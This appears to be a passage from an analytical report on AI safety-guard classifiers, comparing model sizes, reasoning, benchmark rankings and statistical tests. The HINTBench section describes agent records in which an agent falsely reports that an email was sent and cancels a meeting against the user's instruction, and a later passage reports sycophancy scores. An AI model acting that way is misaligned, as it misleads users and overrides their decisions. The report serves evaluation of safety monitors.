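| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 0.72 / 0.92 / 0.81 | 2.1 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.66 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.86 / 1.00 / 0.92 | at least 3.7 | 0.96 / 0.56 / 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.91 / 0.99 / 0.95 | 3.7 | 0.96 / 0.64 / 0.77 | 1.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.84 / 0.99 / 0.91 | 3.4 | 0.89 / 0.65 / 0.75 | 1.3 |
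| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.64 / 0.99 / 0.77 | 2.8 | 0.95 / 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.5 |

On the e-commerce test without reasoning, the 32B model scores 32 points higher in F1 than the 8B. The 8B model hardly ever raises a false alarm, while the 32B flags far more often. Their d′ values stay within about 0.15 of each other for any base rate from 10% to 50%, so most of the F1 gap seems to come from the threshold. Reasoning raises both models' d′ by about 1.5 and cuts the F1 gap to three points.

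The scope test is harder. Without reasoning, the 8B model flags almost nothing and the 32B model flags almost everything, yet both have a precision of 0.50. The simplest explanation is that half the items are unsafe and neither model can tell which. A program that flags everything would then get about the same F1 as the 32B model's 0.66.

With reasoning on, size does help on the scope test. Both models catch 96% of the unsafe items, but the 32B has fewer false alarms, with a precision of 0.64 against 0.56. Because recall is the same, this comparison doesn't depend on the normal-curve model. Training on changing policies can also help an 8B model, as it did for YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which comes within two points of the reasoning 32B model's F1 without writing out its reasoning first.

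Neither test included a model below 8B. YuFeng-XGuard's developers left the 0.6B version out of the training on changing policies, so they had little reason to test it.

### What reasoning adds to a guard

Ordinary Qwen3 models differ from guards in both training and reasoning, so a cleaner test of reasoning is to train the same guard with and without it. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran this test at Nvidia by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's training data twice, once on the labels alone and once with explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

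Reasoning raised average F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard safety tests and from 0.845 to 0.878 on custom policies. Almost all of the custom-policy gain came from CoSA, a test in which the policy can contradict the guard's training, for example by allowing slurs in a game. F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882 on CoSA, but only from 0.871 to 0.876 on the other custom-policy test.

The full explanations made each verdict take 171% longer. Cutting them to one sentence reduced the extra time to 35% and kept the whole gain on standard tests, but only about a quarter of the gain on custom policies. Another guard was trained to work with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it scored 0.847 on standard tests, higher than the guard trained on labels alone, so a guard can benefit from training on explanations even when it doesn't write any.

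An 8B guard therefore gains little from reasoning at run time when the operator's policy is fixed, but gains more when the rules change. Sreedhar and colleagues found the same trends with Gemma 3 4B, but that model comes from another family, so their work can't show whether reasoning helps small guards more than large ones.

### Records of what agents did

Some tasks are too hard for guards of any size. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 596 records of AI agents at work, averaging 24 steps each. Nobody attacks the agents, but in most records the agent makes a dangerous mistake of its own. In one, an email fails to send and the agent tells the user that it went through. In another, the agent cancels a meeting after the user tells it not to.

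The table gives results on the 536 synthetic records. Accuracy is for equal numbers of safe and unsafe records, and false-positive rates and d′ are calculated from the published recalls. AgentDoG is a guard made for agent records, and the last four rows are ordinary Qwen3 models.

| Model | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.3 | 0 | 50.2 | – |
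| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.3 | 0 | 50.8 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.5 | 8.8 | 51.0 | 0.1 |
| AgentDoG 7B (Qwen version) | 95.8 | 92.6 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.5 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.0 | 0.7 | 61.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.0 | 0.7 | 66.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82.0 | 30.1 | 76.8 | 1.4 |

All four guards score close to 50%, some because they flag almost nothing and AgentDoG because it flags almost everything. These scores are weak evidence of what the guards could learn, because Wang and colleagues gave each guard its own standard prompt, and a false report about an email isn't in the harm categories of Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. They gave the ordinary models a long prompt that described five kinds of mistake and included an instruction to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt.

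Among the ordinary Qwen3 models, the 235B is far more accurate than the rest, but it also flags far more records. Its d′ is the lowest of the four, but this is weak evidence of a reversal because the 14B and 32B models each raised just one false alarm in 136 safe records, which makes their d′ values very uncertain. The 235B's operating point is also too far from the others for d′ to rank them reliably.

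More reasoning doesn't reliably help on this task. Claude Opus 4.6's average F1 over the two classes fell from 79.1 with no extended reasoning to 75.3 with the largest reasoning budget, and GPT-5.5's fell from 73.0 at low effort to 68.8 at high effort.

Training on the right kind of material makes a much bigger difference. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms each: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a record of one agent, and a record of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard on the 8,482 items this produced. The model learned the labels and also learned, through a method called contrastive learning, to represent different forms of the same case in similar ways. These are F1 scores on three tests whose formats or rules weren't in the training data.

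| Test | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 4B | UniGuard 0.6B | UniGuard 4B | UniGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent records) | 9.8 | 8.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| PolicyGuardBench (web agents and written rules) | 4.3 | 8.0 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| DynaBench (user-defined policies) | 56.7 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Before the new training, both Qwen3Guard models failed on agent records, and the 4B model scored almost 14 points higher than the 0.6B on user-defined policies. Afterwards, the three model sizes scored within about a point of one another on every test. Removing the contrastive part of the training lowered the 0.6B model's score by 20.5 points on average.

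The equal scores don't prove that a 0.6B guard is as capable as an 8B one. On Wen and colleagues' PolicyGuardBench, flagging everything would score 59.5, and all three UniGuard models score only five or six points higher. If ATBench has equal numbers of safe and unsafe records, flagging everything there would score 66.7, about the same as all three models. Higher scores are possible on PolicyGuardBench, where PolicyGuard 4B, which Wen and colleagues trained for this task, gets 87.6. The UniGuard results do show that a larger model added little with this training data. DynaBench is the most useful of the three tests here because the small model started well behind and caught up.

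### Does a guard ever get worse because it is larger?

In true inverse scaling, a larger guard with the same training, policy and template would be worse at separating unsafe items from safe ones because of its size. The best remaining candidate is Google's own results for ShieldGemma, where the 27B model usually scores slightly lower than the 9B in AUPRC. The choice of threshold can't explain that gap, although optimal F1 mostly favours the 27B.

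Young suggested memorization of public benchmarks as one possible reason for the reversals in that study. To check for this, Young compared accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts, which is 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one, so a permissive guard loses accuracy on the new set even if it has memorized nothing. If each guard had its overall recall and false-positive rate on both sets, Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy would fall from 51% to 27%, and the stricter 1B's only from 60% to 58%. The mix of prompts alone would make the larger guard seem to generalize much worse.

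That can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, since the same calculation predicts a loss of only three points. Qwen3Guard did miss many more of the new prompts, but they may be harder, because many present a harmful request as business or research, and some may fall outside the guard's policy. Testing the memorization hypothesis would require new prompts as difficult as the public ones, and several sizes of the same guard.

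A related explanation is overfitting, which happens when a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Larger models have more capacity to overfit. This fits the labels-only experiment by Liu and colleagues, which showed the sharpest decline with size in any guard series. The decline disappeared when they added reasoning to the training data, so size can't be harmful in general. Labels alone may give a large model too little to learn from, though unstable training could also explain the decline.

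Sreedhar and colleagues provide some evidence against overfitting in reasoning guards. Their 8B guard averaged 0.746 on standard tests after normal training on 500 examples. Training for 50 passes over a set of 500 examples should encourage overfitting, but the guard then scored 0.828, close to the 0.841 it reached with the full data. They didn't repeat this at other sizes or with training on labels alone, so overfitting remains untested as an explanation for the results of Liu and colleagues.

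Larger guards score better than smaller ones in most direct comparisons, including all five size series that Wu and colleagues tested. They also found that guards built on Qwen models generally beat guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma, so the choice of base model matters as well as size.

### Inverse scaling in other language models

Inverse scaling does occur elsewhere. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) summarizes findings from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. On some of these tasks, the larger models used their extra capacity in unhelpful ways, such as imitating bad patterns in the input or following misleading cues.

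*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains one such task, called hindsight neglect. The model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, based on its odds, not its result. The examples in the prompt have correct answers, but in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The model then gets a bet with good odds that lost. Small models answer more or less at random, while larger ones learn from the examples to judge bets by their results, and beyond about 10²² training operations they do worse than chance.

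A guard could similarly learn to react to alarming words, and a larger guard might learn that shortcut more thoroughly. The shortcut should lower scores most on XSTest, but *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard's strict-mode F1 on that test rises with each increase in size.

Step-by-step reasoning removes many reversals in other fields, as it did for Liu and colleagues. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined cases where a smaller image-reading model beat a larger one from the same family when both answered directly. On MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, only 8 of 105 reversals remained when both models reasoned first, and in 41 the larger model moved ahead. On MME, which tests perception more, 17 of 35 remained. Reasoning seems to help a large model use what it learned in training, but it can't supply details that the model failed to extract from the image.

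Problem selection can exaggerate the effect. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which models of up to 10B parameters average 66.1% and larger ones average 41.5%. A set of problems chosen because small models do better on them will always show a gap, and these problems make up only 4% to 11% of each benchmark. The paper links the reversal to answer length, which could affect a reasoning guard but would hardly affect one that outputs a single word.

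The choice of scoring rule can determine which model scores better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) evaluated language models' forecasts and found that more capable models did better under one standard scoring rule and worse under another, even though both rules were applied to the same forecasts. Similarly, on Young's prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B has higher accuracy than the 8B model but lower d′.

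Some inverse trends also reverse. The same paper cites Wei and colleagues (2023), who found that performance on many inverse-scaling tasks fell and then rose again as models grew. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that in generation 2.5 of Google's Gemini, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear) than the smaller Flash model, scoring 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was less sycophantic than Flash, scoring 1.46 against 1.53. The paper suggests that Google may have changed its training, but this is unconfirmed.

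Most guard series have only two or three sizes, too few to tell a lasting decline from a temporary dip or an unlucky training run. If ShieldGemma 27B really is slightly worse than the 9B, a larger model trained the same way could be even worse or better than both, and Google released no ShieldGemma model above 27B.

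## Why do rankings change between benchmarks?

Rankings change because benchmarks reward different behaviour. Two well-known prompt tests can rank the same seven guards in almost unrelated orders. Averaging over several tests gives a steadier order, but close results depend on which tests are included, so a smaller guard can beat a larger one because of a single benchmark.

### Measuring the disagreement

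Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

The table ranks the seven guards from other developers in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by F1 on each of two prompt benchmarks. Column d shows the difference between a guard's two ranks.

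| Guard | OpenAI Moderation: F1 (rank) | Aegis: F1 (rank) | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.1 (1) | 70.3 (5) | −4 | 16 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 81.0 (2) | 81.4 (3) | −1 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 80.5 (3) | 69.0 (6) | −3 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 (4) | 71.5 (4) | 0 | 0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 74.1 (5) | 90.3 (1) | 4 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 (6) | 67.8 (7) | −1 | 1 |
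| WildGuard 7B | 72.1 (7) | 89.4 (2) | 5 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 68. With n = 7 guards, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 68 / (7 × (7² − 1)) = 1 − 408/336 = −0.21

So a guard's rank on one test is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. The minus sign means little, because two random orders of seven guards would give a correlation at least this far from zero about two-thirds of the time. Small panels can easily produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two tests of AI agents' safety with seven models, but +0.02 with 18.

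These two benchmarks also rank guards differently in other results. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports its own scores for six of the seven guards, and the correlation between the benchmarks is −0.26, the same as with the Qwen team's scores for those six. In 2024, WildGuard's developers tested seven moderators, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service, and their scores give a correlation of −0.89. Random orders would produce a value that extreme only about once in 80 tries. Two of the seven are Nvidia's Aegis guards, which have an advantage on the Aegis test, but the other five still give −0.90. OpenAI's service came first on OpenAI's own benchmark, with 79.0, and last on Aegis, with 31.9. (All correlations in this section without a named author are calculated from the published tables.)

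The Qwen team's seven guards can also be ranked on its other five prompt benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correlation with OpenAI Moderation | Correlation with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | −0.59 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| WildGuardTest | −0.64 | 0.82 |

Guard rankings on OpenAI Moderation differ most from those on the other benchmarks, most of which agree fairly well with Aegis. Some ranks depend on very small differences, though. On SimpleSafetyTests, four missed prompts separate the top five guards.

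### How guards of equal ability change places

Part of the disagreement comes from the share of unsafe items in each test. Imagine two guards that have the same d′ of 2.1. The strict one catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, while the permissive one catches 70% and flags 5.5%. With the base rates of three real benchmarks, they would get these F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Base rate | Strict guard | Permissive guard |
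|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.649 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.311 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.127 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The strict guard scores 9 points higher than the other guard on the first test and 12 points lower on the last, though both guards are unchanged and equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Real benchmarks also use different safety policies, which can change the rankings further.

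Training data matters too. WildGuard's developers retrained the model four times, leaving out one data source each time. The table shows F1 on three of their five public prompt tests and the average over all five.

| Data left out | ToxicChat | Aegis | HarmBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 86.1 |
| Real users' prompts | 60.5 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 83.9 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 71.5 | 79.4 | 99.4 | 83.6 |
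| Synthetic plain prompts | 75.3 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| Synthetic jailbreaks | 71.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 84.6 |

Leaving out one source of WildGuard's training data never lowers its average score by more than 2.5 points, but it can lower its score on a single test by 10 to 20 points. The drop is often on the test that most resembles the missing data. ToxicChat consists of real users' prompts, and without the real users' prompts in its training data, WildGuard would fall from second to fifth of the seven moderators on that test. The annotator-written data includes 3,099 prompts from the Aegis training set, and without that data, WildGuard would fall from first to fourth on Aegis.

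### What goes into the average

Most papers rank guards by their average score over several benchmarks. A simple average gives each benchmark equal weight, but benchmarks where guards' scores vary widely have more influence on the ranking. In the ten-benchmark prompt table in *YuFeng-XGuard*, scores range from 5.8 to 41.9 on the over-refusal benchmark but only from 95.7 to 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, so SimpleSafetyTests can hardly affect the ranking.

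Llama Guard 3 8B would look much better or much worse in an average that included only one of ToxicChat and the over-refusal benchmark. The table has 16 rows, because each Qwen3Guard model appears in both strict and loose mode. Llama Guard 3 8B is second from last on ToxicChat, with 48.4, but third on the over-refusal benchmark, with 36.7. Twelve of the 16 rows have over-refusal scores of 22 or below.

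The next table shows the averages without the over-refusal benchmark, and then without both that benchmark and S-Eval. YuFeng-XGuard has an advantage on S-Eval because its developers took their safety taxonomy from it and used its data as a foundation of their training set.

| Guard | All ten | Without over-refusal | Without S-Eval as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 82.8 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
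| PolyGuard 7B | 79.4 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 78.1 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 77.7 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.6 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 68.1 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 67.9 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

YuFeng-XGuard's lead over PolyGuard shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.3 and then becomes a deficit of 0.5. The better mode for Qwen3Guard 8B changes twice. Llama Guard 4 12B beats the smaller ShieldGemma 9B only if the over-refusal benchmark is included. Leaving that benchmark out would hide how often some guards block harmless prompts, but the benchmark supplies nearly all of the winner's lead.

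Comparisons within a size series are even more sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, because the gaps are smaller. YuFeng-XGuard 8B averages only 0.25 points higher than the 0.6B version across the ten benchmarks. Of the 252 possible sets of five benchmarks, the 0.6B model has the higher average in 84 (a third), and 80 of those include ToxicChat, where it leads by 3.3 points. A paper that used ToxicChat and four of the others chosen at random would have about a 63% chance of reporting that the smaller guard won. Without ToxicChat, the chance would be about 3%.

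Some papers weight the average by the number of items in each test. *RealGuard* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 8B a weighted average of 65.1 on five reply benchmarks, while the simple average of the same scores is 71.7. The guard does worst on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which together make up about 64% of the items. Liu and colleagues also weight by sample count, and in their tables Llama Guard 2 leads Llama Guard 3 by 2.0 points on replies. With a simple average, it would lead by 0.6.

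### One name, two very different scores

Two papers that name the same benchmark may not have run the same test. SafeRLHF is the clearest example. The table compares F1 scores from the Qwen and YuFeng-XGuard teams, with BeaverTails as a check.

| Guard | SafeRLHF: Qwen / YuFeng | BeaverTails: Qwen / YuFeng |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 / 88.9 | 67.9 / 67.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 / 87.4 | 68.6 / 69.8 |
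| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 / 92.6 | 84.4 / 83.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 44.2 / 70.0 | 62.4 / 70.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 63.3 / 90.0 | 79.5 / 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 70.5 / 90.9 | 86.6 / 86.5 |

On BeaverTails, the two papers' scores for each guard except ShieldGemma are within 1.5 points of each other. Differences in how the two teams ran the guards are therefore unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 45 points on SafeRLHF.

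The lower scores are more common. Liu and colleagues report 44.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 64.2 for WildGuard, and *RealGuard* reports 44.9 and 64.1. These scores probably all come from the test set that WildGuard's developers built. They kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe reply, then sampled 1,000 such pairs. Because each prompt appears with both replies, a guard can't do well by judging the prompt alone. The Qwen team writes that it "generally" follows WildGuard's settings. *YuFeng-XGuard* cites the dataset's paper but describes no subset.

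The two tests must differ in their unsafe replies or their labels, because neither a different share of unsafe replies nor a different kind of F1 can fully explain the gap between 45.2 and 88.9. On a balanced set, an F1 of 45.2 means that Llama Guard 3 8B catches between 29% and 41% of the unsafe replies, provided it does no worse than chance. An F1 of 88.9 requires catching at least 80% of them, whatever their share of the test. *GLiGuard* describes its scores as macro-averaged, which can mean averaging the F1 for unsafe items with the F1 for safe ones, but that would raise 45.2 to 60 at most.

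Differences in the replies are the more likely cause of the change in rankings. WildGuard's developers describe a dataset that shares its prompts with BeaverTails. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the paper that *YuFeng-XGuard* cites, describes a release in which one language model wrote 63.6% of the prompts and the replies were clearer than those in BeaverTails. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses an earlier release, marked "v0", so the name PKU-SafeRLHF covers more than one version. Labels could also play a part, since Suleymanov and colleagues found that some borderline replies in the dataset changed label under stricter rules, but *YuFeng-XGuard* doesn't mention relabelling its test sets.

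If the YuFeng-XGuard team skipped the filter for matched pairs, its test probably also contained mostly unsafe replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model labeled 82.2% of the preferred replies and 97.9% of the rejected ones unsafe, or about 90% overall. With that mix, a program that flagged every reply would have an F1 of about 95, higher than every guard in the YuFeng-XGuard table except YuFeng-XGuard 8B.

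The gap between the larger and smaller models also depends on the version of the test. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B leads the 0.6B model by 3.9 points in the Qwen team's version and by 0.1 in the other. In loose mode, the models tie in the Qwen team's version, and the 8B leads by 2.1 points in the other.

Conflicts like this can spread because papers copy one another's baseline scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* takes its score of 45.2 for Llama Guard 3 8B from the Qwen team. A developer who tested a new guard on the easier version and copied the older scores for rival guards would report a large but meaningless lead. The name Aegis, like SafeRLHF, can refer to different versions of a test. WildGuard's developers used a version with 359 prompts, while *AprielGuard* (2025) uses one with 1,074.

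### Public prompts and new ones

Young checked whether guards had memorized benchmarks by comparing their performance on public prompts and newly written ones. The two sets rank the nine guards very differently, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

Much of the change in rankings comes from the new set's larger share of harmful prompts, which lowers the accuracy of permissive guards. We can estimate a guard's recall on each set by assuming that it passes the same share of harmless prompts in both. Only ten of the 145 new prompts are harmless, so this assumption can shift the estimates by a few points at most.

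| Guard | Accuracy (%), public / new | Estimated recall (%), public / new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 / 33.8 | 91 / 30 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 / 41.5 | 84 / 38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 / 46.9 | 83 / 44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 / 27.6 | 49 / 23 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 / 24.1 | 49 / 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 / 51.0 | 59 / 50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 / 29.7 | 34 / 25 |
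| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 / 49.7 | 50 / 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 / 24.8 | 22 / 19 |

Ranking by recall raises the correlation between the two sets from 0.10 to about 0.6. Llama Guard 3 8B loses 26 points of accuracy but only about three points of recall, while Qwen3Guard's recall falls from 91% to 30%.

The estimates also count against Young's suggestion that smaller guards generalize better. In both size pairs, the larger guard loses less recall. Llama Guard 3 1B loses about nine points and the 8B loses three, while ShieldGemma 2B loses 26 and the 9B loses nine. The larger guards started with less recall, but they also lose a smaller share of it (13% against 15% for Llama Guard, and 26% against 53% for ShieldGemma). ShieldGemma 9B overtakes the 2B on the new prompts, but by only three prompts out of 145.

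Overfitting could still explain Qwen3Guard's fall, and so could the choice of prompts. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour attacks expected to succeed. Many safety policies would let a chatbot answer one of the paper's examples, "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?"

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) uses a more realistic design. It draws its test sets for six new threats from a live service's traffic and adds harmless cases where the traffic has too few. It also tracks six public benchmarks. Because the new sets contain harmless cases, a guard can't get a good score just by being strict.

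### Does the order survive without one benchmark?

Hu reports a much more stable ranking. *Safety-Flag* ranks five general-purpose models by their average over seven benchmarks, then ranks the models again with each benchmark left out in turn. The order by F1 never changes, so the rank correlation with the full ranking is 1.00 all seven times.

Several features of the study make a stable ranking likely. Every benchmark has about as many harmful items as harmless ones, so differences in the base rate can't make strictness raise scores on one test and lower them on another. All five models receive the same items and instructions. Their average F1 scores are also far apart, ranging from 0.824 to 0.443, with gaps of 3 to 20 points between adjacent models. And each reduced average still includes six of the seven benchmarks in the full average.

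The order is less stable on single benchmarks. By accuracy, calculated from the published error rates, OLMo 2 7B ranks second of the five models on XSTest and last on BeaverTails. The rank correlation between those two benchmarks is −0.10, about as weak as that between OpenAI Moderation and Aegis.

When Hu's check is repeated on the seven guards in the Qwen team's table, removing any single benchmark except HarmBench leaves their order by average F1 unchanged. Removing HarmBench changes the order, but its correlation with the full order is still 0.93. So the order by average F1 can be stable even when the guards' orders on two benchmarks are nearly unrelated.

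Removing HarmBench swaps two neighbouring pairs in the ranking, one of which is ShieldGemma 9B and 27B. The 9B model leads by 70.4 to 70.0 with all seven benchmarks but trails by about 0.1 points without HarmBench. The smaller model's lead therefore depends on HarmBench, which contains no harmless prompts.

The choice of metric can affect rankings more than the choice of benchmarks. Hu uses macro-averaged F1, which gives the harmless and harmful classes equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B comes last on this metric because it flags 85% of harmless items. With ordinary F1, it would score about 0.67 based on its average error rates, ahead of OLMo's 0.59.

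Models with similar scores swap ranks most easily. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* ranked six chatbots under 12 versions of a judge's instructions and found that the safest and least safe almost never changed rank, while those in the middle did. Two sizes of the same guard usually have similar average scores, often less than a point apart, so adding or dropping a benchmark can easily reverse their order.

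## How can one tell which cause is at work?

A tester should check the simple explanations first and attribute the gap to size only if none of them accounts for it. Most of these checks need only the guards' raw outputs, but papers rarely publish those, so readers can usually rule out some causes but not all. For example, readers can rule out only some of the possible reasons why Llama Guard 4 12B often scores lower than the smaller Llama Guard 3 8B.

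### Six checks in order

| Check | Possible cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the answers the parser couldn't read, and rerun each guard with its own template | Prompt format | The gap closes once every answer is readable |
| 2. Run a paired test on the items where the guards disagree | Chance | Each guard wins a similar number of the disagreements |
| 3. Compare recall at the same false-positive rate | Threshold | The gap closes or changes direction |
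| 4. Score only the categories that both guards' policies cover | Safety policy | The gap closes on the shared categories |
| 5. Compare base models, training data and training steps | Training | The guards differ in more than size |
| 6. Look at what is left | Limit of ability | The gap remains between guards that differ only in size |

The order matters because an early fault distorts the later checks. Unreadable answers, for example, can lower d′ as well as F1.

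Testers should read the answers their parser could not interpret, as well as count them. In Young's test, Nemotron replied to the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Those are real failures that an operator would also face, whereas a correct verdict in unexpected wording is only a parser problem.

For the fourth check, the tester drops unsafe items from any category, such as profanity, that appears in only one guard's policy, and keeps the safe items. This lowers the share of unsafe items, so recall and the false-positive rate are better measures here than F1.

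The fifth check is hard to pass even when two guards look well matched. Qwen3Guard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B share a base model, and the one with more training data scores higher on reasoning text and replies in TRACE. Wu and colleagues call the link to data volume only suggestive, because the guards may also differ in data quality, labelling and fine-tuning.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests and Llama Guard 4 12B has 98.0. All 100 prompts are unsafe, so F1 converts directly into recall:

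recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

This gives 0.99 for the 8B model and 0.96 for the 12B, or one missed prompt against four.

McNemar's test, which Young used, suits this kind of comparison because it ignores every item on which both guards are right or both are wrong. If b is the number of items that only the first guard got right, and c the number that only the second got right, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

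With so few disagreements, it is more accurate to treat each one as a coin toss. If the 12B model also missed the one prompt that the 8B missed, the two disagreed on three prompts, and the 8B was right on all three. Three tosses land the same way a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). If the models missed entirely different prompts, the 8B was right on four of five disagreements, and p is 0.375. Both values are well above the usual limit of 0.05. Even if one model were right on every disagreement, p would fall below 0.05 only with at least six disagreements.

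Repeated tests of the 12B model give similar numbers of missed prompts. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 98.5, which means three misses. Red Hat AI also found three, and two after compressing the model's weights to 4-bit numbers. Compression is unlikely to have made the guard better at spotting danger, so a difference of one or two prompts is weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

The HarmBench result is harder to interpret because its significance depends on which prompts each guard missed, and the published scores don't show that. The 8B model's score of 99.0 corresponds to about five misses among 239 harmful prompts, and the 12B model's 97.2 to about 13. If the 12B model missed all five prompts that the 8B missed, p is 0.008. If the two models missed none of the same prompts, p is 0.10.

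The published totals are sometimes enough to rule out chance. Young made 45 comparisons, one for each pair of ten guards, and so required a p-value below 0.0011 instead of 0.05, which corresponds to a χ² of about 10.7. For ShieldGemma 2B and 9B, the published recall and false-positive rates limit how many prompts the two models could have disagreed on, and even the largest possible number gives a χ² of about 16 (calculated from the published table). The 2B model's 7.7-point lead in accuracy is therefore too large to be luck in the choice of prompts. The test can't show what caused the lead, though, and part of it came from the threshold.

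### Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate

This check needs a score for each item. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the smaller guard, shows that Llama Guard 3 can supply one from the probability of its first output token. The comparison then takes three steps:

1. Run both guards on the same 1,000 or more safe items.
2. Give each guard the threshold at which it flags 5% of them.
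3. Compare recall on the unsafe items at those thresholds, using a paired test.

If the guards now catch about the same share of unsafe items, the original gap came from the threshold. If the order reverses, as it probably would for Llama Guard 3 1B and 8B on Young's prompts, the threshold had made the better guard score lower.

A false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points when measured on 1,000 safe items and 2.2 points when measured on 100. With only 100 safe items, the threshold also depends on just five prompts.

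*Poly-Guard* avoids score-based measures because several commercial services don't return scores, and because there is no clear evidence that a guard's token probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80% of items scored 0.8 are unsafe. This check can't be run without scores, but it doesn't require calibration because it uses only their order. A badly calibrated guard can still rank unsafe items above safe ones.

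### Llama Guard 3 8B against Llama Guard 4 12B

Meta's model card for the 12B guard, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports that the 12B matches or exceeds the 8B overall, but in most outside tests it scores lower. In the table below, the first four rows come from the Qwen team, the next two from *YuFeng-XGuard* and the last two from Meta's internal test. Meta gives only the 12B's scores and its lead over the 8B, so the 8B's scores in the last two rows are calculated from those figures.

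| Test (F1) | 8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts, average of 7 tests | 79.4 | 75.9 |
| English replies, average of 7 tests | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 46.6 | 41.7 |
| Multilingual replies (PolyGuard) | 65.8 | 53.4 |
| SEval2.0 prompts | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| SEval2.0 replies | 40.8 | 34.4 |
| Meta's test, English replies | 53 | 61 |
| Meta's test, replies in 7 other languages | 51 | 51 |

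**Format.** None of the outside teams reports how many answers its parser couldn't read. But a serious parser fault is unlikely on the common English prompt tests, because three teams got nearly the same scores for the 12B model (73.5, 73.6 and 73.9 on OpenAI Moderation).

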